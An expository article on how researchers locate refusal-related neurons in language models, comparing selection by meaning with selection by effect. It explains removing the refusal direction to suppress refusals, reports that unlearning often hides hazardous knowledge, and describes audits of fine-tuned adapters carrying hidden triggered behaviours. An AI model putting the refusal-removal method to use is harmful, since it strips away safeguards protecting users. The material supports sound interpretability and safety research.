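# Finding Safety-Critical Neurons in Language Models: Selection by Meaning, Selection by Effect, and What Ablation Does to Refusal

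## Neurons, refusal and the two criteria

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers have searched these models for the parts that produce refusals. The smallest parts they commonly examine are neurons, and even a modest model has several hundred thousand of them. Researchers use the term "safety neuron" or "safety-critical neuron" for a neuron they consider responsible for safe behaviour.

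Researchers differ on what makes a neuron safety-critical. Some select neurons by the concept they appear to represent, which is a semantic criterion. Others use a functional criterion and select neurons by their effect on the model's refusals. The two criteria often lead to different neurons. A neuron that becomes active on dangerous requests may be useful for detecting them, but protecting it does little to preserve refusal unless refusal depends on it.

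### From the residual stream to a single neuron

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, and most work on refusal uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores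 determine what the model is likely to write next.

In the original transformer, the MLP multiplied the vector by one matrix, set the negative entries to zero and multiplied the result by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix, which acts as a gate. Models with these gated MLPs predicted held-out text slightly better. The SwiGLU variant reached a log-perplexity of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the original design (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *Prox* (2026) reports that SwiGLU is now the most common gated design and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Google's Gemma models use a closely related design.

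A neuron, in the usual sense, is one hidden unit of such an MLP. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it singly. The unit has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector *g*, an up vector *u* and an output vector *o*. Write *x* for the residual stream after a rescaling step that precedes the MLP. The neuron's activation is then

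*a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor controls how much of the second gets through. The neuron adds *a* × *o* to the residual stream. Its output vector *o* is fixed after training, and only its activation *a* depends on the prompt.

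A neuron can therefore only push the stream along a fixed line, but it can push in either direction. If the gate is open and *u* · *x* is negative, the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of *u* and *o* together doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. So which words a neuron promotes depends on the sign of its activation on the given prompt.

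For any direction *r* of length one in the residual stream, the neuron's contribution along that direction is a simple product:

contribution = *a* × (*o* · *r*)

The same product gives the neuron's direct effect on a token's logit if *r* is replaced with the vector that the final matrix assigns to that token. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the formula in this form, with the caveat that it holds before the model's last normalisation. The formula covers only the direct effect, but later layers also take the altered stream as input, and what they add in response can exceed or oppose that effect.

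The word "neuron" is also used more loosely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation, though they use it for MLP units. Some studies apply it to the outputs of attention heads.

Another objection to studying neurons is that a network need not keep one concept per neuron. Much interpretability research works instead with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) weakened this objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Their result makes it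 reasonable to search for refusal neurons, but refusal is much less well defined than grammatical agreement, so a small set may not exist.

### Refusal as a trained behaviour

Language models learn to refuse during the training that follows a long initial phase of text prediction. In the common sequence that Chen and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations and then on preferences, which are comparisons between better and worse answers. The second stage may use reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a substitute that takes less compute.

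OpenAI traditionally trained its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how brittle this approach was. OpenAI's o3 model refused an openly malicious request but fully answered a blandly worded one for the same information. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to a reward that multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, which leaves room for partial answers and for refusals that offer an alternative. Studies that alter neurons, however, need access to the inside of a model, so they mostly use openly available ones such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They commonly score refusal as yes or no, either by looking for stock phrases in the answer or by asking a second model to judge it. A quicker measure is the refusal margin, which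 is the score of tokens that typically open a refusal minus the score of tokens that open a compliant answer, taken at the start of the reply.

Much current work on the mechanism starts from a result of 2024. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, had first searched for the individual neurons and attention heads behind refusal. They found the rough outlines of a circuit, gained little insight from it, and turned to directions in the residual stream. Their method is short. They ran a model on harmful and on harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt, averaged each group and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one. Scaled to length one, the difference is the refusal direction *r*. Removing it from a residual-stream vector *x* is a projection:

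*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

The inner product measures how far the vector extends along *r*. The subtraction removes that component and leaves the part perpendicular to *r* unchanged.

Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful instructions in open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When it was added, the models refused harmless requests, including one for a list of five books on machine learning. Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what the direction represents, writing that it might stand for harm or danger, or for nothing a person could interpret. They found it by contrasting prompts and validated it by its effect, without using its meaning in either step.

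Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) reviews research that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusing. The 2024 direction is still convenient for studying neurons, because *a* × (*o* · *r*) measures in one number how strongly a neuron pushes towards refusal on a given prompt.

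### Silencing a neuron and patching it

Researchers can investigate what a neuron does by ablating it, which means silencing it. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero while the model runs. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a set of prompts. Ablation by weight sets the neuron's weights to zero, which acts like zero ablation at every token of every prompt and lasts until someone restores the weights.

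Zero ablation and mean ablation are not interchangeable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. A gated neuron does at least approach zero whenever its gate closes. But if a neuron normally stays near some other value, that value is part of the model's normal operation, and forcing it to zero may push the model into a state it never otherwise enters. Refusal can then fail because the model is generally disrupted. Mean ablation stays closer to normal conditions, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it deletes only the information that varies across the prompts used to compute the average. If a neuron is equally active on every harmful prompt and the researcher averages over harmful prompts alone, mean ablation changes nothing, however much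 refusal depends on the neuron.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had in another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in the respect of interest, runs the model on the first, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing the component's activation with the saved one, and compares the outputs.

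If a researcher copies a neuron's activation from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one and the refusal disappears, the original activation was necessary for that refusal. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce a refusal, which it is if the model then refuses the harmless prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why neither property implies the other. If refusal requires two neurons together, silencing either one stops the refusal, so both are necessary, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either neuron is enough, restoring one produces the refusal, but silencing one has no effect because the other still produces it. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment will miss neurons in one of these two arrangements. Real models can also compensate after an ablation, which makes the silenced component look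 less important than it was.

The saved activation may come from a different model. Chen and colleagues took a model with safety training and an earlier version without it, and at every token of the answer they copied the activations of chosen neurons from the safety-trained model into the earlier one. If the answers become safer, those activations are enough to produce the improvement in the earlier model. The safety-trained model might still refuse without the same neurons, since it may have other ways to produce a refusal. Testing this requires silencing them in the safety-trained model.

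Another problem with patching from a safer model is that a late-layer activation already reflects everything the earlier layers computed, so a patched neuron may only pass on a result that other components produced. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this for patching in general, and it is particularly relevant when the two models differ throughout.

### What each criterion measures

Under the semantic criterion, a researcher selects a neuron because of the concept it appears to represent. The evidence can be the texts on which the neuron activates most strongly, or the tokens whose scores its output vector raises most. Finding those tokens requires only the model's weights. If the texts all concern weapons, or the tokens include "illegal" and "sorry", the neuron qualifies, whether or not the researcher has observed the model refuse a request.

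The functional criterion starts from a measure of refusal *R*, such as the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, or the refusal margin. A neuron qualifies if

*R*(intact model) − *R*(model with the neuron altered)

is large. Some studies measure this difference by ablation or patching. With hundreds of thousands of neurons that is slow, so others estimate it by attribution, which uses gradients or a similar calculation to approximate each neuron's effect without removing anything. Nothing in the definition requires the neuron to mean anything to a human reader. Nor does a large difference prove that the neuron is specific to safety. *Tripwire* (2026) raises this problem against earlier selection methods, which fail to separate safety neurons from generally important ones, and a model that has lost something it needs for coherent text will also refuse less well.

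The two criteria can select different neurons for any behaviour, and Ahmad and colleagues provide a clear example outside refusal. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true or false. Using only the weights, they collected neurons and similar components whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In each model, only one or two components drove the verdict, accounting for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect. Others whose meanings were equally clear had no effect or pushed against the verdict.

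Many studies of safety neurons apply neither criterion directly. They rank neurons by activation contrast, which is how much a neuron's activity differs between two conditions, usually harmful and harmless prompts, or a model before and after safety training. This requires neither interpreting the neuron nor intervening on the model. A high contrast shows only that the neuron responds differently. The reason might be the harmfulness of the request, but it might equally be the subject, the tone or some other regularity in how people compile lists of harmful prompts. The calculation also ignores the neuron's output vector, so a neuron with high contrast may have no effect on refusal.

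Researchers on other topics have met the same difficulty. *CRANE* (2026), a study of neurons that respond to particular languages, criticises earlier work for treating selective activation as functional importance. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares the two kinds of ranking for units of attention heads. One ranks units by how much the probability of the correct answer drops when a unit is zeroed. The other, which involves no intervention, ranks them by how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about a prompt's category. The rankings can disagree because they measure different properties of a unit's activity.

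For refusal, the gap has a natural interpretation in *Tripwire*'s conjecture that safety neurons have a detection role, flagging harmful input, and a refusal role, triggering the computation that ends in a refusal. Contrasting prompts is well suited to finding detectors, but only an intervention can show whether a given detector also drives the refusal.

### Two invented neurons

The two criteria can disagree even in a toy model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. The refusal direction is (1, 0), so only the first number of a vector counts towards refusal. The second number represents the topic of danger. Neuron A is most active on texts about dangerous things, and its output vector points almost entirely along the danger axis. Neuron B is active on all sorts of text, with no pattern that a reader would notice. The model refuses when the total along the refusal direction reaches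 1.5. On the harmful prompt, everything other than A and B adds 0.9 to that total.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the harmful prompt | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation on the harmless prompt | 0 | 0.5 |
| Activation contrast | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Output vector | (0.05, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.1) |
| Contribution to refusal on the harmful prompt | 4.0 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Total after zeroing this neuron | 1.7 | 1.1 |
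| Outcome | refuses | complies |

With both neurons intact, the total is 1.9 and the model refuses. A semantic search would choose A, and so would a ranking by contrast, since A's contrast is eight times B's. But A contributes only a quarter as much as B, and the model still refuses when A is silenced, whereas it stops refusing when B is silenced.

Whether silencing B stops the refusal depends on the method. Mean ablation sets B to 0.75, its average over the two prompts. B then adds 0.6, for a total of 1.7, and the model refuses. Patching in B's activation from the harmless prompt gives a total of 1.5, which is exactly the threshold. A study would therefore report B as necessary if it used zero ablation, but not if it used mean ablation.

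Ahmad and colleagues propose measuring such interventions as doses on a common scale. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts of a pair, and −1 sets it to its value on the opposite prompt. Zeroing A is a dose of −1, because A is zero on the harmless prompt. Zeroing B is a dose of −3, well outside the range that either prompt produces. At a dose of −1, altering A lowers the total by 0.2 and altering B lowers it by 0.4. B's effect is still larger, but it is twice A's instead of four times.

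Necessity also depends on the rest of the model. If the other components added 1.4 instead of 0.9, zeroing B would leave 1.6 and the model would still refuse, although B's contribution had not changed. A researcher who silenced B in that model and saw no effect would be wrong to conclude that B had no part in the refusal.

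## Choosing neurons by what they represent

Interpreting neurons takes less compute than ablating them one at a time, and it gives a reason in words for selecting each neuron. Researchers use the word "meaning" both for what they infer from the texts that activate a neuron and for what they infer from the tokens its output vector promotes, but a neuron can be easy to interpret in one way and hard to interpret in the other.

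### Activating texts and their descriptions

To find out what activates a neuron, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token and keeps the passages with the highest values. Gated neurons can also have negative activations, so a careful researcher keeps the passages with the lowest values too. Someone then has to guess what the passages have in common, and the guess depends on the text used. Web pages contain few refusals by chatbots, so a neuron that helps a model refuse might be described as responding to something else, such as apologies in business letters.

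A model has too many neurons for people to read passages for each one, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, used GPT-4. They first gave GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activation at each token, and it wrote a short description of the neuron. Then, given only that description and further passages, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

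Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "the", "Texas", "Colorado" and "Denver" are 0, 0, 6 and 2. From the description "Colorado", a model might predict 0, 0, 9 and 3. The nonzero predictions are 50% too high, but the correlation is 1 because the predictions are proportional to the real activations. From "American places", it might predict 0, 8, 8 and 8, which lowers the correlation to 0.47. The vaguer description would still do well on an easier test, such as telling passages that activate the neuron from random passages, because most random passages don't mention American places.

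The procedure now costs little to run. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model of eight billion parameters to write the descriptions and published one for each of the roughly 460,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. To find refusal neurons in such a database, a researcher can run a semantic search for "apology" or "illegal activity" and take the closest matches.

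### Tokens promoted by the output vector

Vocabulary projection applies the formula for a neuron's direct effect to every token *t* in the vocabulary, with the activation left out:

score of *t* = *o* · *w*ₜ

where *w*ₜ is the token's vector in the model's final matrix. Sorting the vocabulary by this score puts the tokens that the neuron promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. When the activation is negative the two ends trade places.

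An early use of this in safety research is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). They studied the tendency of GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model with no refusal training, to continue some prompts with insults and obscenities. They first trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate toxic comments from others using the residual stream. The probe's weights form a vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream, so they could rank the model's neurons by how closely each output vector matched the probe's direction. Vocabulary projection then showed that many of the top-ranked neurons promoted curses and slurs. When they subtracted some of these neurons' output vectors from the residual stream, the model's text became less toxic.

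Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic continuations. The training hardly changed the output vectors, but it shifted the residual stream slightly, which made the toxic neurons less active. The capacity for toxic text was still in the weights. This account of DPO was influential, although in a later test the neurons they had picked accounted for only part of the improvement. Their selection also depended on the probe, which can detect information in the residual stream that the model doesn't use.

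Plain projection treats a neuron's output as if it reached the final matrix untouched. That is roughly true of the last layers and doubtful for the early ones, since every later layer can respond to the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector alters another, here how a change in the residual stream at a given layer alters it at the end. The J-lens averages this matrix over many token positions. If *J* is the average for the neuron's layer, the score becomes

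score of *t* = *w*ₜ · (*J* *o*)

If the later layers made no difference, *J* would leave *o* unchanged and the formula would reduce to plain projection. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients from some positions can corrupt the average. As a preliminary remedy, they group similar activations, fit a separate matrix to each group and mostly discard the groups that give bad readings.

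### Neurons with unrelated inputs

The usual objection to choosing neurons by what they represent is that single neurons tend to respond to unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short description covers all of these, so a semantic search will either miss the neuron or choose it for one of its roles. In the second case, silencing the neuron will also disrupt its other roles.

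The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the surplus as overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, no neuron would be worth interpreting on its own. Measurements from 2023 seemed to support this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in an Anthropic study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that OpenAI's automated descriptions, a project he had started, explained about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders.

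Two further observations suggested that individual neurons were a poor unit of analysis. The representation of a concept appeared to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. If either were true of refusal, it would be hard to locate. The same request for help with a crime might involve unrelated neurons in each layer, each contributing only a small part of the refusal.

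Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the overlap to be in the residual stream instead, because the need for compression is much greater there. She argues that having it in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. The sizes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make this plausible, since its roughly 460,000 neurons all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

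### The case for neurons in 2026

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reopened the question in October 2026. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate poles. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He cautions that these shares depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single function.

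He thinks most of the remaining mixtures grew from a single origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons looked mixed because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often active where the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't show this because it examined only the preceding text.

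Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers tested three ways the neurons might be unreadable.

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly would reveal little about it if most of its effect came from weak activations. In a test of this, setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero at each token raised the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9 per cent. Most of the influence came from activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But the 2.9 per cent is an average over text in general, and refusal is rare enough that it could deteriorate considerably without raising that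 average much.

A neuron might also have too many roles to list. To check this, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later ones were affected by it, then grouped these small circuits into clusters they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others, and the rest had a handful.

The last question was whether descriptions are precise enough to predict anything. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and judge models used it for several tasks. The judges could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which made the task easy. In a harder task, a model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description, and the researchers ran the network with the simulated values in place of the real ones. This recovered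 73 per cent of the recoverable damage that ablating the neuron causes. The descriptions also enabled a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. The 73 per cent result is the best evidence of the three about behaviour, because it scores a description by what the network loses without the neuron.

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme appeared later the same month. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from a neuron's output vector and read it through the J-lens. Their leading example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". The automated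 description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. The sign of the activation matters here too. The neuron's gate is open only when the activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure measures only what a neuron adds on a particular occasion. A neuron could still become active in many unrelated contexts, or promote one set of tokens when its activation is positive and a different set when it is negative. The result therefore doesn't contradict the old objection, which was about inputs, but it does show that neurons mix unrelated concepts much less in their outputs.

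"Promotes John" is a good summary of the neuron for a researcher who wants to understand the model, but it is less reassuring for one who wants to edit it. Silencing the neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of a hacking tool will also interfere with its recall of a fact about the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap answered the objection about layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. On the third objection, they largely agreed with the earlier work that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two posts, puts the number between 44 and 273 for 15 of 18 test facts. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that link *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to García Márquez, the model named Borges, another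 Latin American writer. The neurons involved in a fact mostly represented something related to it, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but still readable. If refusal works like this, a semantic search could produce a sensible-looking list of refusal neurons, but silencing any one of them would do almost nothing.

### Detectors, steering vectors and audits

A readable neuron isn't necessarily useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons chosen by meaning with tools that need training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without labelled examples of the behaviour.

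The first test used the chosen neurons' activations to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is respectable for a method without training data, but labelled examples of harmful text are easy to obtain, so a trained classifier remains the sensible choice in most cases. Detection also tests only what a neuron responds to, and a neuron can detect harmful text very well without affecting the rest of the model.

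The second test used the neurons' output vectors for steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs to change its behaviour. The neurons did about as well as trained methods. This is the more interesting result for refusal because steering is an intervention. It shows that adding a vector chosen for its meaning can be enough to shift behaviour, but the neuron may not produce that shift in normal operation, where its activation may be small or may occur on other prompts.

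Their audits used neurons for another purpose, to find out what fine-tuning had done to a model. 新智元 reports that there were 68 adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model hints at but never says, and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set. It identified the behaviour in 40 per cent of audits when it had only the model's outputs, in 61 per cent when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and in 75 per cent when it had neuron readings as well.

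One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using a description of each adapter's training. This is a weakness, but it applied to all three sets of tools, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. Shone and Dunlap link the success to their finding that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, so a neuron's old description is still informative about the new behaviour.

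Reading neurons also helped in studying models that had gone through unlearning, which is training intended to remove hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to 新智元, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the highest probability to the correct answer on most of the cybersecurity questions they had answered correctly before the training. In some of these models, a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 were responsible for suppressing certain answers.

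Selecting neurons by meaning may miss those behind one form of suppression. Several methods strongly amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. A search for neurons about hacking would probably have missed them, because the passages that activate them don't concern hacking. Shone and Dunlap found these changes by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Safety training might also affect refusal through neurons that are active on all kinds of text, in which case a list compiled from descriptions would omit them.

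### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's claims about sparsity came from one model, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenged them within weeks. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9 per cent. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP, and six were mixtures of experts.

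inneratom-ai found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many per token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
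| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The main figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on how the neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but they also left intact a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai puts the share kept under Goodfire's rule at about 18 per cent. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough.

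Neurons in experts look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from the sorting. It is unclear whether this is also true of Goodfire's model, since its routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

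These results are good evidence that a person could not read everything a large model does at one token. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because the 286,000 neurons are those needed to predict text in general with hardly any loss, and a single behaviour may need far fewer, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. The number of neurons also doesn't measure how readable each one is. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent. The question is harder to settle for closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the large laboratories can check whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.

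### Where meaning borders on function

A neuron's push along the refusal direction *r* is *a* × (*o* · *r*), where *a* is the neuron's activation and *o* is its output vector. A description of the texts that activate the neuron concerns *a*. It helps predict whether the neuron will be active on a harmful request, but not what effect that activity will have. Vocabulary projection concerns *o*, which is part of the neuron's direct effect, so it is already close to the functional criterion. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders make a similar distinction between input features and output features.

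Unlike plain projection, the J-lens includes the average response of later layers, so it roughly estimates how a change in the neuron's activity affects the model's output. This is close to attribution, but the J-lens averages over all kinds of text and ignores how active the neuron is on harmful prompts. Tigges and colleagues' simulation test also comes close to measuring function, but it starts from a description of the neuron's activity and judges that description by how much damage it repairs.

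Ranking neurons by *o* · *r* also requires knowing what scores chance would produce. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Among 460,000 such vectors, the one best aligned with any chosen direction would have an inner product of about 0.07 with it. A neuron with that score could easily top the list without having anything to do with refusal, and the tokens it promotes might still look suggestive to a reader who expects to find a refusal neuron.

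The two readings also lead to different choices between the two invented neurons described earlier. A search of activating texts selects neuron A, and a search of output vectors selects neuron B. B is the right choice only if it is active enough. If its activation on the harmful prompt were 0.1 instead of 1.0, B would contribute 0.08 to refusal, less than A's 0.2, but the search of output vectors would still select it.

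## Choosing neurons by how their activity differs

A neuron's description gives at best a rough idea of how active the neuron will be on a harmful request. To rank neurons by activation contrast, researchers measure each neuron's activity under two conditions and keep the neurons whose activity differs most.

Some researchers give the same text to a model before and after safety training, so any difference in neuron activity must come from the training. Others compare a single model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Neither comparison isolates refusal. Safety training, for example, also changes a model's tone and how it lays out an answer.

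### The same text before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues studied the versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned each pretrained base model on ordinary chatbot conversations, then used DPO to train it to prefer less harmful answers. This gave them a base, a fine-tuned and a safety-trained version of each model.

To find the neurons that safety training had affected, they had the fine-tuned model answer 200 prompts and then ran both it and the safety-trained model over those same answers. Had each model read its own answer, a difference in activation might have reflected only the different words. Each neuron then received a change score, the root mean square of the difference:

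change score = √( mean of (*a*₂ − *a*₁)² )

Here *a*₁ is the neuron's activation in the fine-tuned model, *a*₂ is its activation in the safety-trained model, and the mean is over all the answer tokens, about 40,000. Because the differences are squared, a neuron that changes by 2 on only one token in four gets the same score as one that changes by 1 on every token. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron gets the same score whether training made it more active or less.

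Most neurons hardly changed. Only 876 of the about 350,000 neurons in Llama 2 scored above 0.1. Chen and colleagues kept the top 20,000 in each model, which is 5.7 per cent of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma. They chose that number by testing how many neurons it took to make the fine-tuned model safer.

Chen and colleagues then copied these neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Ordinary activation patching is used to study the prediction of a single token, which is too little to judge whether an answer is safe, so they reran both models and repeated the patch for every token of the answer.

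A separate model scored the finished answers for harm, with lower scores for safer answers. A refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6, and a list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4. The score measures safety more broadly than a count of refusals would, since a harmless answer can score low without being a refusal.

On BeaverTails, a set of test questions, the fine-tuned Llama 2 scored −2.4 on average. With 20,000 neurons patched, it scored −12.0, slightly better than the safety-trained model's −11.8. Chen and colleagues report that patching recovered over 90 per cent of the safety-trained model's performance. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the paper's 2025 revision, gives the same figure.

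The percentage depends on whether it is measured from zero or from the fine-tuned model's score. Patching moved Gemma's BeaverTails score from −8.2 to −12.6, compared with −13.6 after safety training. The patched model reached 93 per cent of the final score but made only 81 per cent of the improvement, because the fine-tuned model was already fairly safe. The scores in the 2024 version give the following shares of the improvement on four tests.

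| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

Even the lowest of these is a large effect for so few neurons, and patching barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text.

When Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 random neurons, matched to the chosen ones layer by layer, the answers became no safer. This result wasn't inevitable, since altering so many neurons can shift a measurement whichever ones they are. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a study of whether models recognise that they are being tested, found such a shift. Replacing the activations of 30,000 random neurons had about 54 per cent of the effect of replacing those of 30,000 targeted neurons on one measure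 of that awareness.

Chen and colleagues also patched successive blocks of 20,000 neurons down their ranking, and patching quickly became less effective as the change scores fell. This is their best evidence that the score tracks influence on safety, at least for large groups. It doesn't show that each neuron in the top block matters, since a few thousand of them could produce most of the effect.

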